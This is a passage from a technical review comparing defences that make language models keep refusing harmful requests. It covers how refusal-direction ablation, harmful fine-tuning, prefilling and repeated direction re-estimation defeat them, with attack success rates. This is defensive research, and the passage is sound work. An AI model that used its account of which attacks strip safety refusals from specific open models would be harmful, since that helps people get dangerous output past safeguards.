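At a probability of 0.3, the model had mostly learned to survive the removal of the training direction and was almost as vulnerable as before to a new estimate. A developer who tested only the original direction would have seen success fall from 76.6% to 11.1% and might have released the model. In the notation of the previous section, M fell a long way while R hardly moved. At 0.5, both attacks failed almost completely, so on this model stronger training did produce resistance that a new estimate could not undo. It also made the model refuse more harmless prompts,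 including nearly half of them at the highest setting. (The test prompts were ones that tend to provoke mistaken refusals.)

The two teams disagree about whether to keep re-estimating the refusal direction during training. Xie and colleagues built a variant of DeepRefusal that follows ReFAT in doing so, and ablation succeeded against it 75.8% of the time. They found that the new directions were unstable and often no longer controlled refusal. The ReFAT paper had reported a success rate of 10.4% on the same model with frequent re-estimation. The implementations differ in many other ways, so neither result settles whether to re-estimate the direction, but the gap suggests that small design choices have large effects.

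Abu Shairah and colleagues measured how often models refused after ablation. Without the extended-refusal defence, the rate was 20.7% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 15.1% for Qwen2.5-3B and 13.6% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. With it, the rates were 92.7%, 90.9% and 96.7%. Ablation also damaged the defended models more than the undefended ones. On Llama-2, the share of coherent replies fell from 100% to 89.1% and the MMLU score from 46.4 to 41.8. Even if every incoherent reply counted as a refusal, more than 80% of replies would still have been coherent refusals.

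The damage fits the theory that longer refusals entangle refusal with other abilities. In undefended Qwen2.5-1.5B, ablation cut the distance between the average activations on harmful and benign prompts by 37.8%, compared with 13.4% in the extended-refusal version. But the comparison models had no additional safety training. A model fine-tuned on the same 4,289 prompts with short refusals would show how much of the improvement comes from the longer text. The attack always used a difference in means to find the refusal direction, so these scores give little information about attacks that find refusal in other ways.

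### ART and attacks that retrain the model

Kuo and colleagues first tested ART on Gemma-3-1B. The success rate of ablation fell from 93% to 49%, that of prefilling from 20% to 5%, and that of the two combined from 96% to 67%. Prefilling is only partly a held-out attack, because ART trains on complete harmful replies and so penalises continuing a harmful opening. The model also refused 11% of ordinary instructions after training, up from none.

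On Llama-3.1-8B, Kuo and colleagues compared ART with five safeguards designed against harmful fine-tuning, and also added ART to two of them, TAR and SEAM. Their fine-tuning attack made 20 passes over 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The table gives success rates for ART and all the safeguards except Booster, which reduced the fine-tuning attack's success rate to 71.8%.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Ablation |
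|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM + ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR + ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART lowered the success rate of ablation by 34 percentage points but did not lower that of fine-tuning. If ART had made refusal harder to remove in general, fine-tuning should have become at least somewhat less effective. An attacker who finds ablation unreliable can instead fine-tune the model, which succeeds about 77% of the time.

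Combining ART with TAR worked better than TAR alone against both attacks, and nearly as well as ART alone against ablation. The two kinds of training seem to protect against different things without interfering much with each other, which is a reason to combine them, though two-thirds of the harmful requests still succeeded after ablation. These figures use the best of many ablation settings for each prompt, so a single attempt would succeed less often. Kuo and colleagues describe ART as a first attempt at defending against ablation.

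### Tests by another team

In November 2026, Brugere and colleagues published a benchmark that tests seven defences, including ReFAT and ART, under five attacks on eight base models from several families, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. The first attack is the usual difference-in-means ablation. The second, affine concept editing (ACE), removes the same direction but includes an offset, because harmless prompts don't necessarily have a value of zero along that direction. The third fits a self-organising map (SOM), a grid of points spread over the harmful activations, and removes several local directions. The fourth, Heretic, is an automated tool that searches for the best layer, strength and number of directions. The fifth is prefilling.

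The researchers trained each defence three times on each model, and repeated the first three attacks with three samples of prompts for every trained model. Earlier studies of these defences had usually varied only one of the two sources of chance, or neither. Mean harm scores across the base models were:

| Attack | Undefended | ReFAT | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means ablation | 0.455 | 0.643 | 0.368 |
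| ACE | 0.462 | 0.563 | 0.386 |
| SOM | 0.418 | 0.518 | 0.351 |
| Heretic | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.371 |
| Prefilling | 0.339 | 0.503 | 0.286 |
| Mean | 0.499 | 0.586 | 0.352 |

Models trained with ReFAT were more harmful than undefended models under every attack except Heretic. Overfitting to the training metric can't fully explain this, because the ReFAT models also did worse under difference-in-means ablation, the attack that ReFAT simulates during training. A narrow defence like those described in the previous section would at least have done well against that attack.

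Prefilling doesn't involve a refusal direction, so the rise under prefilling may mean that the fine-tuning itself weakened the models' original safety training, as fine-tuning on harmless data often does. ReFAT has no public code, so Brugere and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper and chose their own training data. They used Alpaca, a set of plain instructions, for the harmless examples, whereas Yu and colleagues had used conversations and 150 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

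Poor settings don't seem to be the main problem. In a separate search on Qwen2.5-7B, Brugere and colleagues tried 100 configurations of ReFAT, varying the ablation probability, the layers and the size of the trained component. The top-ranked configuration had a mean harm of about 0.57, compared with 0.70 at the default settings and 0.47 for the undefended model. The search did not vary the training data or the learning rate, so it doesn't rule out the explanation above.

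On average, ART does better than no defence, but its results differ greatly between models. On Llama-3.2-1B, it cut harm under difference-in-means ablation from 0.452 to 0.027, although many of that model's replies were evasive. Harm rose from 0.097 to 0.518 on Phi-4 and from 0.647 to 0.831 on Qwen3-14B.

The learning rate may partly explain this. Brugere and colleagues trained a small adapter instead of all the weights, and they note that ART's published learning rate is too low for an adapter. They raised the rate only for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, and ART did well under ablation on both. The other six models used the published rate, so the average probably understates what ART can do. The benchmark also tested ART alone, though ART's designers intended it mainly as an addition to other safeguards.

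Brugere and colleagues included their own defence, INSEP, which aims to make the refusal direction hard to estimate. It had the lowest mean harm, at 0.083. They did not test DeepRefusal or extended refusal. They ran every defence at its default settings, which favours INSEP because they chose its defaults for this kind of test. The results therefore give reason to doubt that ReFAT's original figures carry over to other models and training data, but they don't prove that ReFAT fails when its designers train it.

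A smaller check in the same paper matches the independent finding by Kuo and colleagues that a model can resist ablation without resisting fine-tuning. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-1B, the harm score was 0.762 with ART, 0.769 with ReFAT and 0.727 without a defence. On the same model, ART had held harm to 0.049 under the worst of the ablation attacks.

### When refusal has more than one direction

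A model trained to refuse without a fixed estimate of its refusal direction may still be vulnerable to an attacker who estimates the direction again. Suppose harmless prompts have activations near (0, 0) and harmful ones near (4, 0), so the refusal direction is (1, 0). A model trained to refuse with this direction removed can learn to shift harmful prompts to (4, 3). Removing the original direction then leaves (0, 3), which is enough to trigger a refusal. But an attacker who repeats the estimate on the new model gets (0.8, 0.6), and removing that direction moves harmful prompts to (0, 0), where the harmless ones are.

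This may be roughly what happened to DeepRefusal at an ablation probability of 0.3. Re-estimating the direction during training, as ReFAT and ART do, should prevent this particular workaround. For refusal to survive the removal of any single direction, the model has to mark different harmful prompts in different ways. If half of them are at (4, 0) and half at (0, 4), the difference in means is a diagonal. Removing it leaves (2, −2) and (−2, 2), so both groups can still trigger refusal, and an attacker has to remove both directions.

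Several studies suggest that refusal already has this kind of structure before any such defence is applied. Besides the cones described earlier, Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to find several individual directions that work independently of one another. Piras and colleagues (2026) developed the SOM attack and reported that removing several directions suppresses refusal better than removing one. According to Brugere and colleagues, the SOM attack also broke a defence that had withstood removal of a single standard direction.

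However, a model could represent refusal in many directions and still depend mainly on one of them. Joad and colleagues (2026) identified 11 distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, but found that steering a model along any of them has nearly the same effect on how often it refuses. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, reviews this evidence along with work by Wang and colleagues, who found that a single dimension is enough to steer safety refusals. Young also cites a study of a 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training moved refusal to an earlier layer instead of spreading it over more dimensions. Such a model would better resist an attack aimed at the old layer, even though its refusal would be no more widely distributed.

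The benchmark only modestly supports the idea that these defences are mainly vulnerable to attacks on several directions. ART's average harm under SOM, 0.351, is slightly lower than under difference-in-means ablation. The gap was clearer when Brugere and colleagues searched for better ART settings on Qwen2.5-7B. The top-ranked configuration cut harm under difference-in-means ablation from 0.801 to 0.038, but harm under SOM was 0.446, more than twice the undefended model's 0.197. The second-ranked configuration cut ablation harm to 0.028, but harm under prefilling was 0.677, compared with 0.101 for the undefended model.

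Both cases come from single training runs, so they show that such trade-offs can happen but not how common they are. The search's scoring included prefilling and ACE, but not difference-in-means ablation or SOM. Even so, a developer who looked only at ordinary ablation would have thought either model was very well protected.

Xie and colleagues tested DeepRefusal on Llama-3-8B using two kinds of direction built by Wollschläger and colleagues' method and a third taken from the boundary of a linear classifier. Attack success rates were 90.6%, 46.8% and 66.9% against the original model, and 0.0%, 0.0% and 1.3% after DeepRefusal training. Training on one fixed direction had therefore protected this model against other estimates too. The Llama-2 result shows that the same training can leave another model exposed to a simple re-estimate, so developers would need to repeat these tests on each model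 they release.

### Resistance in newer open models

A model's resistance to ablation is better evidence of depth if nobody trained for it. Some developers of ablation tools believe that newer open models have become harder to strip of refusals. Young tested this in November 2026 on five pairs of older and newer releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. He applied several direction-based methods to each model, along with arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA). ARA adjusts weight matrices so that their outputs on harmful prompts resemble those on harmless ones, without looking for a refusal direction. Every method had the same search budget and the same limit on the average change to the model's first output token.

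Young then counted how many of 972 held-out harmful prompts each edited model still refused. After direction-based removal, the newer releases' refusal rates differed from their predecessors' by −1 to +37 percentage points. After ARA, the differences ranged from −26 to +34 points. Only OLMo's increase under direction-based methods was clearly larger than the variation Young expects between runs. Gemma's increase under those methods came entirely from a set of prompts about malicious code, and on the public test sets, refusal was easier to remove from the newer Gemma model.

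Some newer models are more resistant to ablation, but release date doesn't reliably predict which ones. Young's review includes better evidence that ordinary training choices can affect resistance. In a comparison of 24 open models, safety-training method and architecture predicted vulnerability to ablation better than size did. In a study of one small model, adding safety material throughout pretraining gave the most resistance.

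Greater resistance to ablation does not necessarily mean deeper safety training, even when resistance was not a training target. Some newer architectures rescale each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which can restore part of an ablated direction. Later layers can also compensate for an edit to an earlier one. Either effect would raise a model's ablation resistance without changing how it represents refusal, and Young did not measure how much each contributed. His scores also come from a search of only 100 trials per method, so an attacker with more computing time might remove refusals that survived his tests.

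ARA would be a demanding held-out attack for ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART, because all three train models to withstand the removal of estimated directions. In Young's comparison, switching from direction-based methods to ARA changed which newer models looked more resistant. ARA lost less of its effectiveness than the direction-based methods on the newer Gemma and OLMo models, and apparently more on one of the newer Qwen models. Young ran ARA only once on each model for these comparisons.

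## Making harmful and harmless prompts look alike inside the model

ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART leave the refusal direction easy to find and train the model to refuse without it. Another approach is to make the attacker's estimate of that direction inaccurate. If the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts nearly coincide, the difference in means is mostly noise, and removing it should not affect refusal. INSEP, the defence that Brugere and colleagues published with their benchmark, aims for this by training the model to make harmful and harmless prompts less separable along the estimated direction.

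A low separability score doesn't show whether the model is safer. Refusal may no longer depend on anything that ablation can remove, or it may work much as before but no longer be detectable by one method.

### How INSEP trains

INSEP reads the activations entering each layer at the last token of the prompt. It estimates the refusal direction r as the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts. It then computes separability, d, which is the squared gap between the two groups' means along r, divided by the sum of their variances. Training re-estimates r from every batch, so rotating the refusal signal into a new direction isn't enough to lower d. By default, the loss uses the layer with the highest d at each step.

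INSEP chooses its training prompts adversarially. At each step, it draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then trains on the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart. To find them, it whitens the activations (rescales them to vary equally in every direction) and picks the axis along which harmful prompts lie farthest from the harmless average. It has to fix an axis first because activations have more dimensions than the batch has prompts, so some direction will always separate a batch perfectly.

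There are about 10³⁷ ways to choose 64 prompts from 128. Brugere and colleagues show that once the prompts are sorted along the axis, the best choice is always a run of consecutive prompts. That leaves 65 possible runs in each group, or 4,225 pairs to check. On Qwen2.5-7B, harm under difference-in-means ablation was 0.052 with this search and 0.110 with random selection.

The full loss, with its default weights, is

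L = 4 · d/d₀ + 4 · R + 2 · C + 2 · P

where d₀ is the separability before training. R is high when the model gives a low probability to the original model's own refusals of harmful prompts. C does the same for the original model's answers to harmless prompts. P is high when the model fails to refuse after a compliant opening, which training draws from a pool of 86. Training lasts 150 steps and changes only a small adapter, leaving the original weights frozen.

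The last three terms matter because the easiest way to make two groups of prompts look alike is to erase the information that distinguishes them. Linear concept erasure methods such as LEACE do this deliberately. LEACE changes activations so that no linear classifier can detect a chosen concept, and applying it to refusal would remove the refusal behavior too. An INSEP model still has to refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so it must keep information about the difference somewhere.

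### What disappears and what remains

The groups can overlap along r and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose, for example, that activations have two independent, normally distributed coordinates, and that the harmful mean minus the harmless mean is (0.3, 0.1). In both groups, the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 0.0001.

The difference in means points along (0.95, 0.32), mostly in the first coordinate. Along this line, the averages are 0.32 apart and the standard deviation is 0.95. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives d′ = 0.33. The corresponding AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher on the readout than a random harmless one, is 0.59, barely better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

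A better readout takes the spread into account and relies almost entirely on the second coordinate, where a gap of 0.1 equals ten standard deviations. The distance between the groups, measured this way, is

√(0.3²/1 + 0.1²/0.0001) ≈ 10

and the AUC is almost exactly 1. Statisticians call this the Mahalanobis distance. INSEP's separability score for the same data would be only 0.056, because the score covers the first line and ignores the second.

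The trained models show the same pattern. On held-out prompts at layer 8 of Llama-3.2-1B, the AUC along the estimated refusal direction fell from 0.997 to 0.488. A linear readout of the whitened activations still reached 0.999, down from 1.000. Brugere and colleagues also trained four INSEP models for six times the normal number of steps:

| Training steps | Gap between means | Standard deviation | d′ | AUC, difference in means | Mahalanobis distance | AUC, whitened readout |
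|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.13 | 0.39 | 5.40 | 0.999 | 18.63 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 1.92 | 0.912 | 10.71 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.28 | 0.596 | 6.14 | 1.000 |
| 150 (default) | 0.09 | 1.33 | 0.08 | 0.584 | 4.67 | 0.998 |
| 450 | 0.36 | 1.94 | 0.13 | 0.530 | 2.90 | 0.974 |
| 900 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.520 | 2.68 | 0.996 |

By step 150, d′ had fallen by more than 98% and could fall little further. The Mahalanobis distance, which the loss doesn't include, had fallen by 75% and kept shrinking. So training also brought the groups closer by a measure it wasn't optimising, but never close enough to make them hard to tell apart.

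The table shows some of the causal Goodhart effect described earlier, in which a model lowers separability by spreading each group out without moving the averages. The standard deviation more than tripled by step 150. But with the original gap of 2.13 between the averages, that spread would still have given a d′ of 1.6, so most of the improvement came from moving the averages together, which does make an attacker's estimate worse. In the middle layers of the undefended model, directions estimated from separate sets of 300 prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical. After INSEP, it was 0.78.

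A direction can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones without playing any part in refusal, so the AUC of 0.999 doesn't prove that INSEP merely moved the refusal direction. The whitened readout already separated the two groups at the first layer of the undefended model, before the model could have done much of the computation that determines whether it refuses, so the readout probably reflects what the prompts are about.

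Low separability also doesn't guarantee that refusal survives ablation. Removing the exact difference in means always makes the two group averages equal at that layer. In the two-dimensional example, this would also remove the whitened readout's advantage. If refusal depended only on a linear readout of that layer, it would disappear. For refusal to survive, the attacker's estimate of the difference must be too rough to remove the whole gap, or the model must encode refusal another way, such as in a nonlinear pattern, at another layer or at another token. Only attacks on the trained model can show whether refusal survives.

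### Evidence that INSEP does more than improve its score

Brugere and colleagues tried ablating the whitened direction because it was the best linear separator left. On undefended Llama-3.2-1B, this attack worked fairly well, with a harm score of 0.395 compared with 0.540 for difference-in-means ablation. On the INSEP models it scored 0.036, about the same as the 0.032 for difference in means, so the information that survived training did not help this attack.

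The researchers also gave the attacker prompts from CatQA, which INSEP never trained on. This check was needed because the attacks in the main benchmark estimated the refusal direction from largely the same sources as INSEP's training data. With the new prompts, the AUC along the estimated direction rose to 0.65, so harmful and harmless prompts were easier to separate than on familiar prompts. But harm after ablation was still 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model.

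The best evidence comes from removing parts of the loss. The table gives mean harm scores on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | Difference-in-means ablation | ACE | SOM | Heretic | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.801 | 0.576 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 0.101 |
| Full INSEP | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.022 |
| No separability term | 0.381 | 0.037 | 0.391 | 0.439 | 0.010 |
| No refusal term | 0.263 | 0.065 | 0.113 | 0.156 | 0.008 |
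| No prefilling term | 0.270 | 0.141 | 0.129 | 0.181 | 0.062 |

The version without the separability term is the control described earlier, which has the same behavioural training but no internal target. That training alone cut harm under difference-in-means ablation by about half and accounted for all of the improvement under ACE and prefilling. The separability term produced the rest of the improvement under difference-in-means ablation and large improvements under SOM and Heretic. The SOM result is especially useful because that attack removes several local directions that the loss doesn't target, so a model that had only learned to mask the difference in means would be less likely to resist it.

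But the separability term doesn't account for all of the protection. Removing either the refusal term or the prefilling term raised harm under ordinary ablation about fivefold, even though separability was still in the loss. Unless those versions also ended training with higher separability, a low score protects the model only in combination with direct training on refusals. Removing the term for harmless answers gave even lower harm under ablation, 0.030, but only because the model was broken and gave direct answers to just 58% of requests.

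How well INSEP works also depends on its settings and the base model. In a search over 100 configurations on Qwen2.5-7B, the top three had harm under ordinary ablation of 0.308, 0.017 and 0.030, each from a single training run. On Mistral-7B, the default configuration cut harm under ablation from 0.720 to 0.318, a much weaker result than on the other models. On Phi-4, it raised refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts from about 10% to 22%.

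### Where the protection runs out

INSEP lowers separability at the last token of the prompt. But a chat model processes several fixed tokens after the user's instruction, and an attacker can estimate a direction at any of them. On Llama-3.2-1B, moving the estimate back by one token raised harm under difference-in-means ablation from 0.039 to 0.128. When the attacker could search over the last five tokens and all layers and use the best of three attacks, worst-case harm reached 0.328.

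That is still much better than the undefended model's 0.795, so the protection partly carried over to positions that training ignored. One would expect this partial transfer if the model had partly fitted the measurement. Training on all five positions reduced worst-case harm to 0.133 but took 500 steps instead of 150. It also turned the position search from a held-out attack into one the model had trained against, so the new score doesn't measure how the model would do against the next variation.

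INSEP gives almost no protection against fine-tuning. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it. Brugere and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a separate threat and don't claim to stop it, so this result doesn't mean that INSEP fails as a defence against ablation. But it does rule out treating low separability as a sign that safety training is deep in general, because a model with almost no separability along the refusal direction was about as easy to retrain as one without INSEP.

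The largest gap in the evidence concerns attackers who adapt to the defended model. Heretic adapts its settings to each model, but its candidate directions still come from a difference in means. Brugere and colleagues didn't test an attacker who optimises a direction on the INSEP model by its effect on refusal, as Wollschläger and colleagues' method does. They also cite a 2026 attack by Nanfack and colleagues that matches the covariance of the two groups as well as their means. Testing this attack would be particularly informative because INSEP leaves the groups easy to distinguish once covariance is taken into account. The attack may fail, as ablation along the whitened direction did. But other researchers have found that activations can be reshaped to make internal classifiers inaccurate while behaviour persists, so the low AUC can't replace a test of these attacks.

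### Replacing the refusal signal with an alias

INSEP tries to shrink the signal that the attacker measures. Other defences leave refusal working much as before and give the attacker something misleading to measure. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) proposed AMRA, which edits a model's weights without further training.

AMRA first finds the main directions in which each layer's output differs between harmful and harmless prompts. It then edits the matrices that write to the residual stream, replacing these directions with random vectors called aliases. For example, a matrix that used to write 2r, where r is one of these directions, now writes 2a, where a is its alias. The alias wouldn't trigger refusal in later layers, so AMRA also edits the matrices that read from the residual stream. It fits these corrections on sample prompts so that each later layer computes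 roughly what it would have computed from the original signal.

Truong measured refusal on a scale where higher scores mean stronger refusal. He re-estimated the direction on each defended model before removing it. On Llama-3-8B, the score after ablation was 5.69 without AMRA and 7.85 with it, compared with about 10 before any attack. On Gemma-2-9B, AMRA raised the score from −16.01 to −1.31, but an unattacked model scores about 7, so ablation still removed most of the refusal. The edits had little effect on Llama's other abilities, but on Gemma they cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 56.2% to 33.6%.

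These tests used only one attack, difference-in-means ablation. Brugere and colleagues later rebuilt AMRA from the paper and ran their five attacks on seven base models. Its average harm score was 0.162, the second-lowest after INSEP, but this figure is misleading because AMRA left fewer than 70% of replies coherent on five of the seven models, and only 19% on Gemma-2-2B.

AMRA's effect is easier to judge on the two models that stayed coherent. On Llama-3.2-1B, it lowered harm from 0.452 to 0.296 under ordinary ablation and from 0.832 to 0.527 under Heretic. Harm under prefilling, which needs no estimate of a direction, hardly changed (0.448 to 0.426). On Mistral-7B, harm fell from 0.720 to 0.425 under ordinary ablation and from 0.893 to 0.730 under Heretic. These gains are modest, and largest where the attack relies on the estimate that AMRA disturbs. Better settings may help. Truong had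 tuned AMRA for each model, and a search on Qwen2.5-7B found a version with almost no harm under any of the five attacks and 88% coherent replies.

Truong acknowledges that the method makes the refusal vector harder to locate but doesn't strengthen it. The method is also useful only if applied before a model's first release, because anyone who has the original weights can ablate the vector from those instead.

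### Adding a decoy

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, leave the refusal signal in place and add a larger one next to it. Their method, DDO, picks neurons that contribute little to a model's output, as few as one per edited layer, and rewrites their weights. Each rewritten neuron measures a, the position of the activation along the refusal direction, and adds a decoy at right angles to it with strength

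s · β · a² · σ(βa)

Here s and β are constants, and σ is the logistic function, which is near 0 for large negative inputs and near 1 for large positive ones. This makes the decoy strong on harmful prompts and weak on harmless ones. With β = 1 and s = 5, a harmful prompt at a = 3 gets a decoy of about 42.9, and a harmless one at a = −1 gets about 1.3. The two groups differ by 4 along the refusal direction and by about 41.5 along the decoy, so the difference in means points almost entirely along the decoy and has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the refusal direction.

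Muhamed and colleagues prove more generally that the overlap between the attacker's chosen directions and refusal can't exceed the refusal signal in the attacker's data divided by the strength of the weakest chosen direction. The theorem limits what the attacker selects but doesn't prove that refusal survives. As with INSEP, removing an exact difference in means makes the group averages equal, including their refusal components. To get from low overlap to low compliance, they also assume that compliance rises at most in proportion to overlap.

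The defence optimises only the decoy directions and freezes the rest of the model. One term in the loss simulates an attacker who estimates the difference in means on the defended model and removes it. The term penalises any resulting change in the model's output. The other terms preserve refusals and normal answers, and make the model refuse from the first word of its reply to a harmful prompt. A run takes about two minutes on one graphics processor.

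On Llama-3-8B, DDO cut the average success rate of four versions of standard ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%. Random decoys reduced it only to 72.3%. Without the simulated attacker, the rate was 43.2%, which means much of the gain came from training against this attack. Success stayed below 10% on five other model families, and Heretic's success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 88.7% to 18.0%.

The results change when the attacker repeats the attack. Muhamed and colleagues let an attacker remove one direction per layer, estimate a new one with the first removed, and continue this way for up to eight rounds. They used a version of DDO with eight groups of decoys that respond to slightly different directions. The table gives attack success rates. RepBend, a defence that fine-tunes the model's internal representations, had the lowest worst-case rate of the trained defences in this test.

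| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 73% | 64% | 47% | 34% | 63% | 69% | 69% | 59% | 73% |
| DDO | 0% | 10% | 28% | 29% | 65% | 56% | 49% | 53% | 65% |
| RepBend | 4% | 20% | 21% | 28% | 43% | 56% | 58% | 42% | 58% |

An attacker can stop at the best round, so the last column matters most. DDO's worst case is only 8 percentage points below that of the undefended model, although its first-round result looked like complete protection. All eight rounds take 15 to 20 minutes. The attacker does lose some quality, since the DDO model scored 6.17 out of 10 on a conversation test after five rounds, compared with 7.47 for the undefended model after one. RepBend didn't do much better, so repeated estimation is a problem for trained defences too.

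Adding more decoys limits how strong they can all be. If a total strength of B is spread over k independent directions, the weakest gets at most B/√k, so with four decoys the weakest can be at most half as strong as a single decoy. In a separate test, going from one decoy group to four raised the success rate of single-direction ablation from 10% to 27%.

DDO's nonlinear response makes it better than simpler ways of moving the signal. Muhamed and colleagues also tried rotating the refusal direction and adding decoys that grow in proportion to it. Attackers who re-estimated the direction succeeded 68% of the time against rotation and 92% against the proportional decoys. Against DDO, their success rate stayed between 6% and 12% as the sample grew from 32 to 1,024 prompts of each kind. The extra prompts didn't help much because they only made the attacker's estimate of the decoy more precise.

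*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) describes a third method of this type, which separates what the attacker observes from what the model uses. One adapter corrupts the signal at the layer where the attacker measures it, and another restores it at the next layer. With a strict limit on how much the attack could change the model's normal output, the lowest refusal rate Heretic could reach rose from 16.25% to 71.75%, averaged across four Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models. The paper reports that the remaining weakness is concentrated in global direction estimates.

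### What would count as more than concealment

If a model still depends on a direction that ablation can remove, and the attacker just has trouble finding it, the defence has only concealed refusal. This resembles obfuscated gradients in image classifiers. Concealment can still stop people who rely on a standard tool, but it becomes much less useful once someone updates the tool.

A direct test of AMRA or DDO would remove the original model's refusal direction, which the defence's developers know, from the defended model and check whether refusal survives. If refusal disappeared, the defence would have been protecting only the location of the direction. DDO's threat model excludes an attacker who has the original model, which is a fair assumption about real attackers for a defence meant for new releases, but a test of the mechanism can use information that real attackers are unlikely to have.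 Since AMRA moves the signal to an alias, its test should also remove the alias.

Some evidence suggests that DDO has a broader effect. On Llama-3-8B, it reduced GCG's success rate from 27.7% to 1.7% and PAIR's from 55.1% to 37.5%. Both attacks change only the prompt and never estimate a refusal direction, so hiding one wouldn't obviously stop them. The decoys may strengthen refusal, as Muhamed and colleagues suggest for GCG, but DDO's loss also trains refusals directly. Running the same prompt attacks on a version without the simulated attacker would help separate these effects. Showing that DDO resists ablation itself would require a worst-case attack success rate well below the undefended model's after many rounds, at similar response quality.

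INSEP has passed more of the relevant tests, especially the comparison without its separability term and the failed attack along the whitened direction. It still needs to be tested against an attacker who looks for directions by their effect on refusal, with access to every layer and token position and enough compute to adapt to the trained model. If no small set of directions could restore compliance without damaging the model, that would be good evidence that INSEP changed how refusal works. If one direction were enough, then INSEP, like AMRA and DDO, would be a way of making that direction harder to find.

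## Pushing harmful representations away from where they were

INSEP, AMRA and DDO all protect refusal, so a model can still write the harmful answer if an attacker gets past them. Circuit breakers, introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024), are meant to disrupt the model's ability to write that answer. The method uses representation distance as its training target, changing the model until its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original model's. Zou, Phan and colleagues expected that later layers would then be unable to continue the text.

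### How representation rerouting trains

Refusal training teaches a model to enter a refusing state when it reads a harmful request. Zou and colleagues argue that the model can still reach the internal states it needs to produce a harmful answer, and that any successful attack must put it in those states, whatever the prompt looks like. Training the model so that those states are unusable therefore requires examples of harmful output, but not examples of attacks.

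The technique, called representation rerouting, uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set holds harmful requests with harmful replies. The retain set holds ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. A safety-trained model tends to enter its refusing state as soon as it processes a harmful request, so the researchers also included harmful replies with the requests removed. For Llama-3-8B, they added refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing as before.

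A frozen copy of the original model reads the same text as the model in training. With h₀ for the original activation and h for the new one, the loss is

L = c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text
  + c₂ · ‖h − h₀‖ on retained text

The cosine similarity in the first term is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activation was (3, 4), a new activation of (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96, and (−4, 3) has a cosine of 0. The second term, the retain loss, grows as activations on ordinary text drift from their old values. During training, c₁ falls to half its starting value while c₂ rises from almost nothing to the same level, so disruption comes first and repair later. The loss compares activations at layers 10 and 20, and training changes only a small adapter. A run of 150 steps takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

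This loss avoids the extremal problem described earlier, in which a model increases the distance just by producing larger activations. Cosine similarity ignores size, and the cut-off at zero removes any reward for increasing the angle beyond 90 degrees. The activations often grew much larger anyway, although the loss didn't reward this. RMU, the unlearning method, instead pushes activations towards a random vector, but Zou and colleagues couldn't get that kind of loss to converge here.

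### What a low loss leaves open

When the rerouting loss reaches zero, activations on the training texts are at right angles to their original directions at two layers. Almost any new direction will meet this condition, because Llama-3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 entries and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero.

Some of those directions would make the model write gibberish, but others might leave its abilities intact. Rotating every activation by 90 degrees, for example from (3, 4) to (−4, 3), brings the loss to zero without destroying any information, and a later layer could in principle reverse the rotation. Zou and colleagues make this less likely by leaving the layers after the twentieth unchanged, but the loss contains no term for what the model writes, so only tests of the model's behaviour can show whether its abilities are intact.

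The wider gap is that the loss doesn't cover attacks that reach a harmful answer through activations unlike any in the circuit breaker set. Zou and colleagues tested this by sorting their harmful examples into six categories and training a separate model on each. Every model resisted requests in its own category well, but its resistance to other categories depended largely on how similar they were to its own. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities generalized better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime.

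They also trained simple classifiers on the same two sets of text, to flag harmful activations and stop the reply. They set the threshold so that the classifiers raised about as many false alarms as the circuit-breaker model. On Mistral-7B, the better classifier cut average attack success from 80.6% to 14.3%, while rerouting cut it to 11.2%. On Llama-3-8B, the classifier cut it from 32.6% to 6.8%, while rerouting cut it to 3.1%. So a detector trained on the same examples achieved most of rerouting's improvement. This suggests that rerouting behaves much like a detector built into the weights, with similar blind spots, though the attackers in this test did not optimise against the classifiers. Building the detector into an open-weight model has an advantage, because anyone running the weights could leave out a separate one.

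### The original results

The table gives attack success rates from Zou and colleagues' tests. The steering attack changes activations along a direction linked to refusal, and the embedding attack alters the model's input vectors.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | With circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
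| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Steering | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
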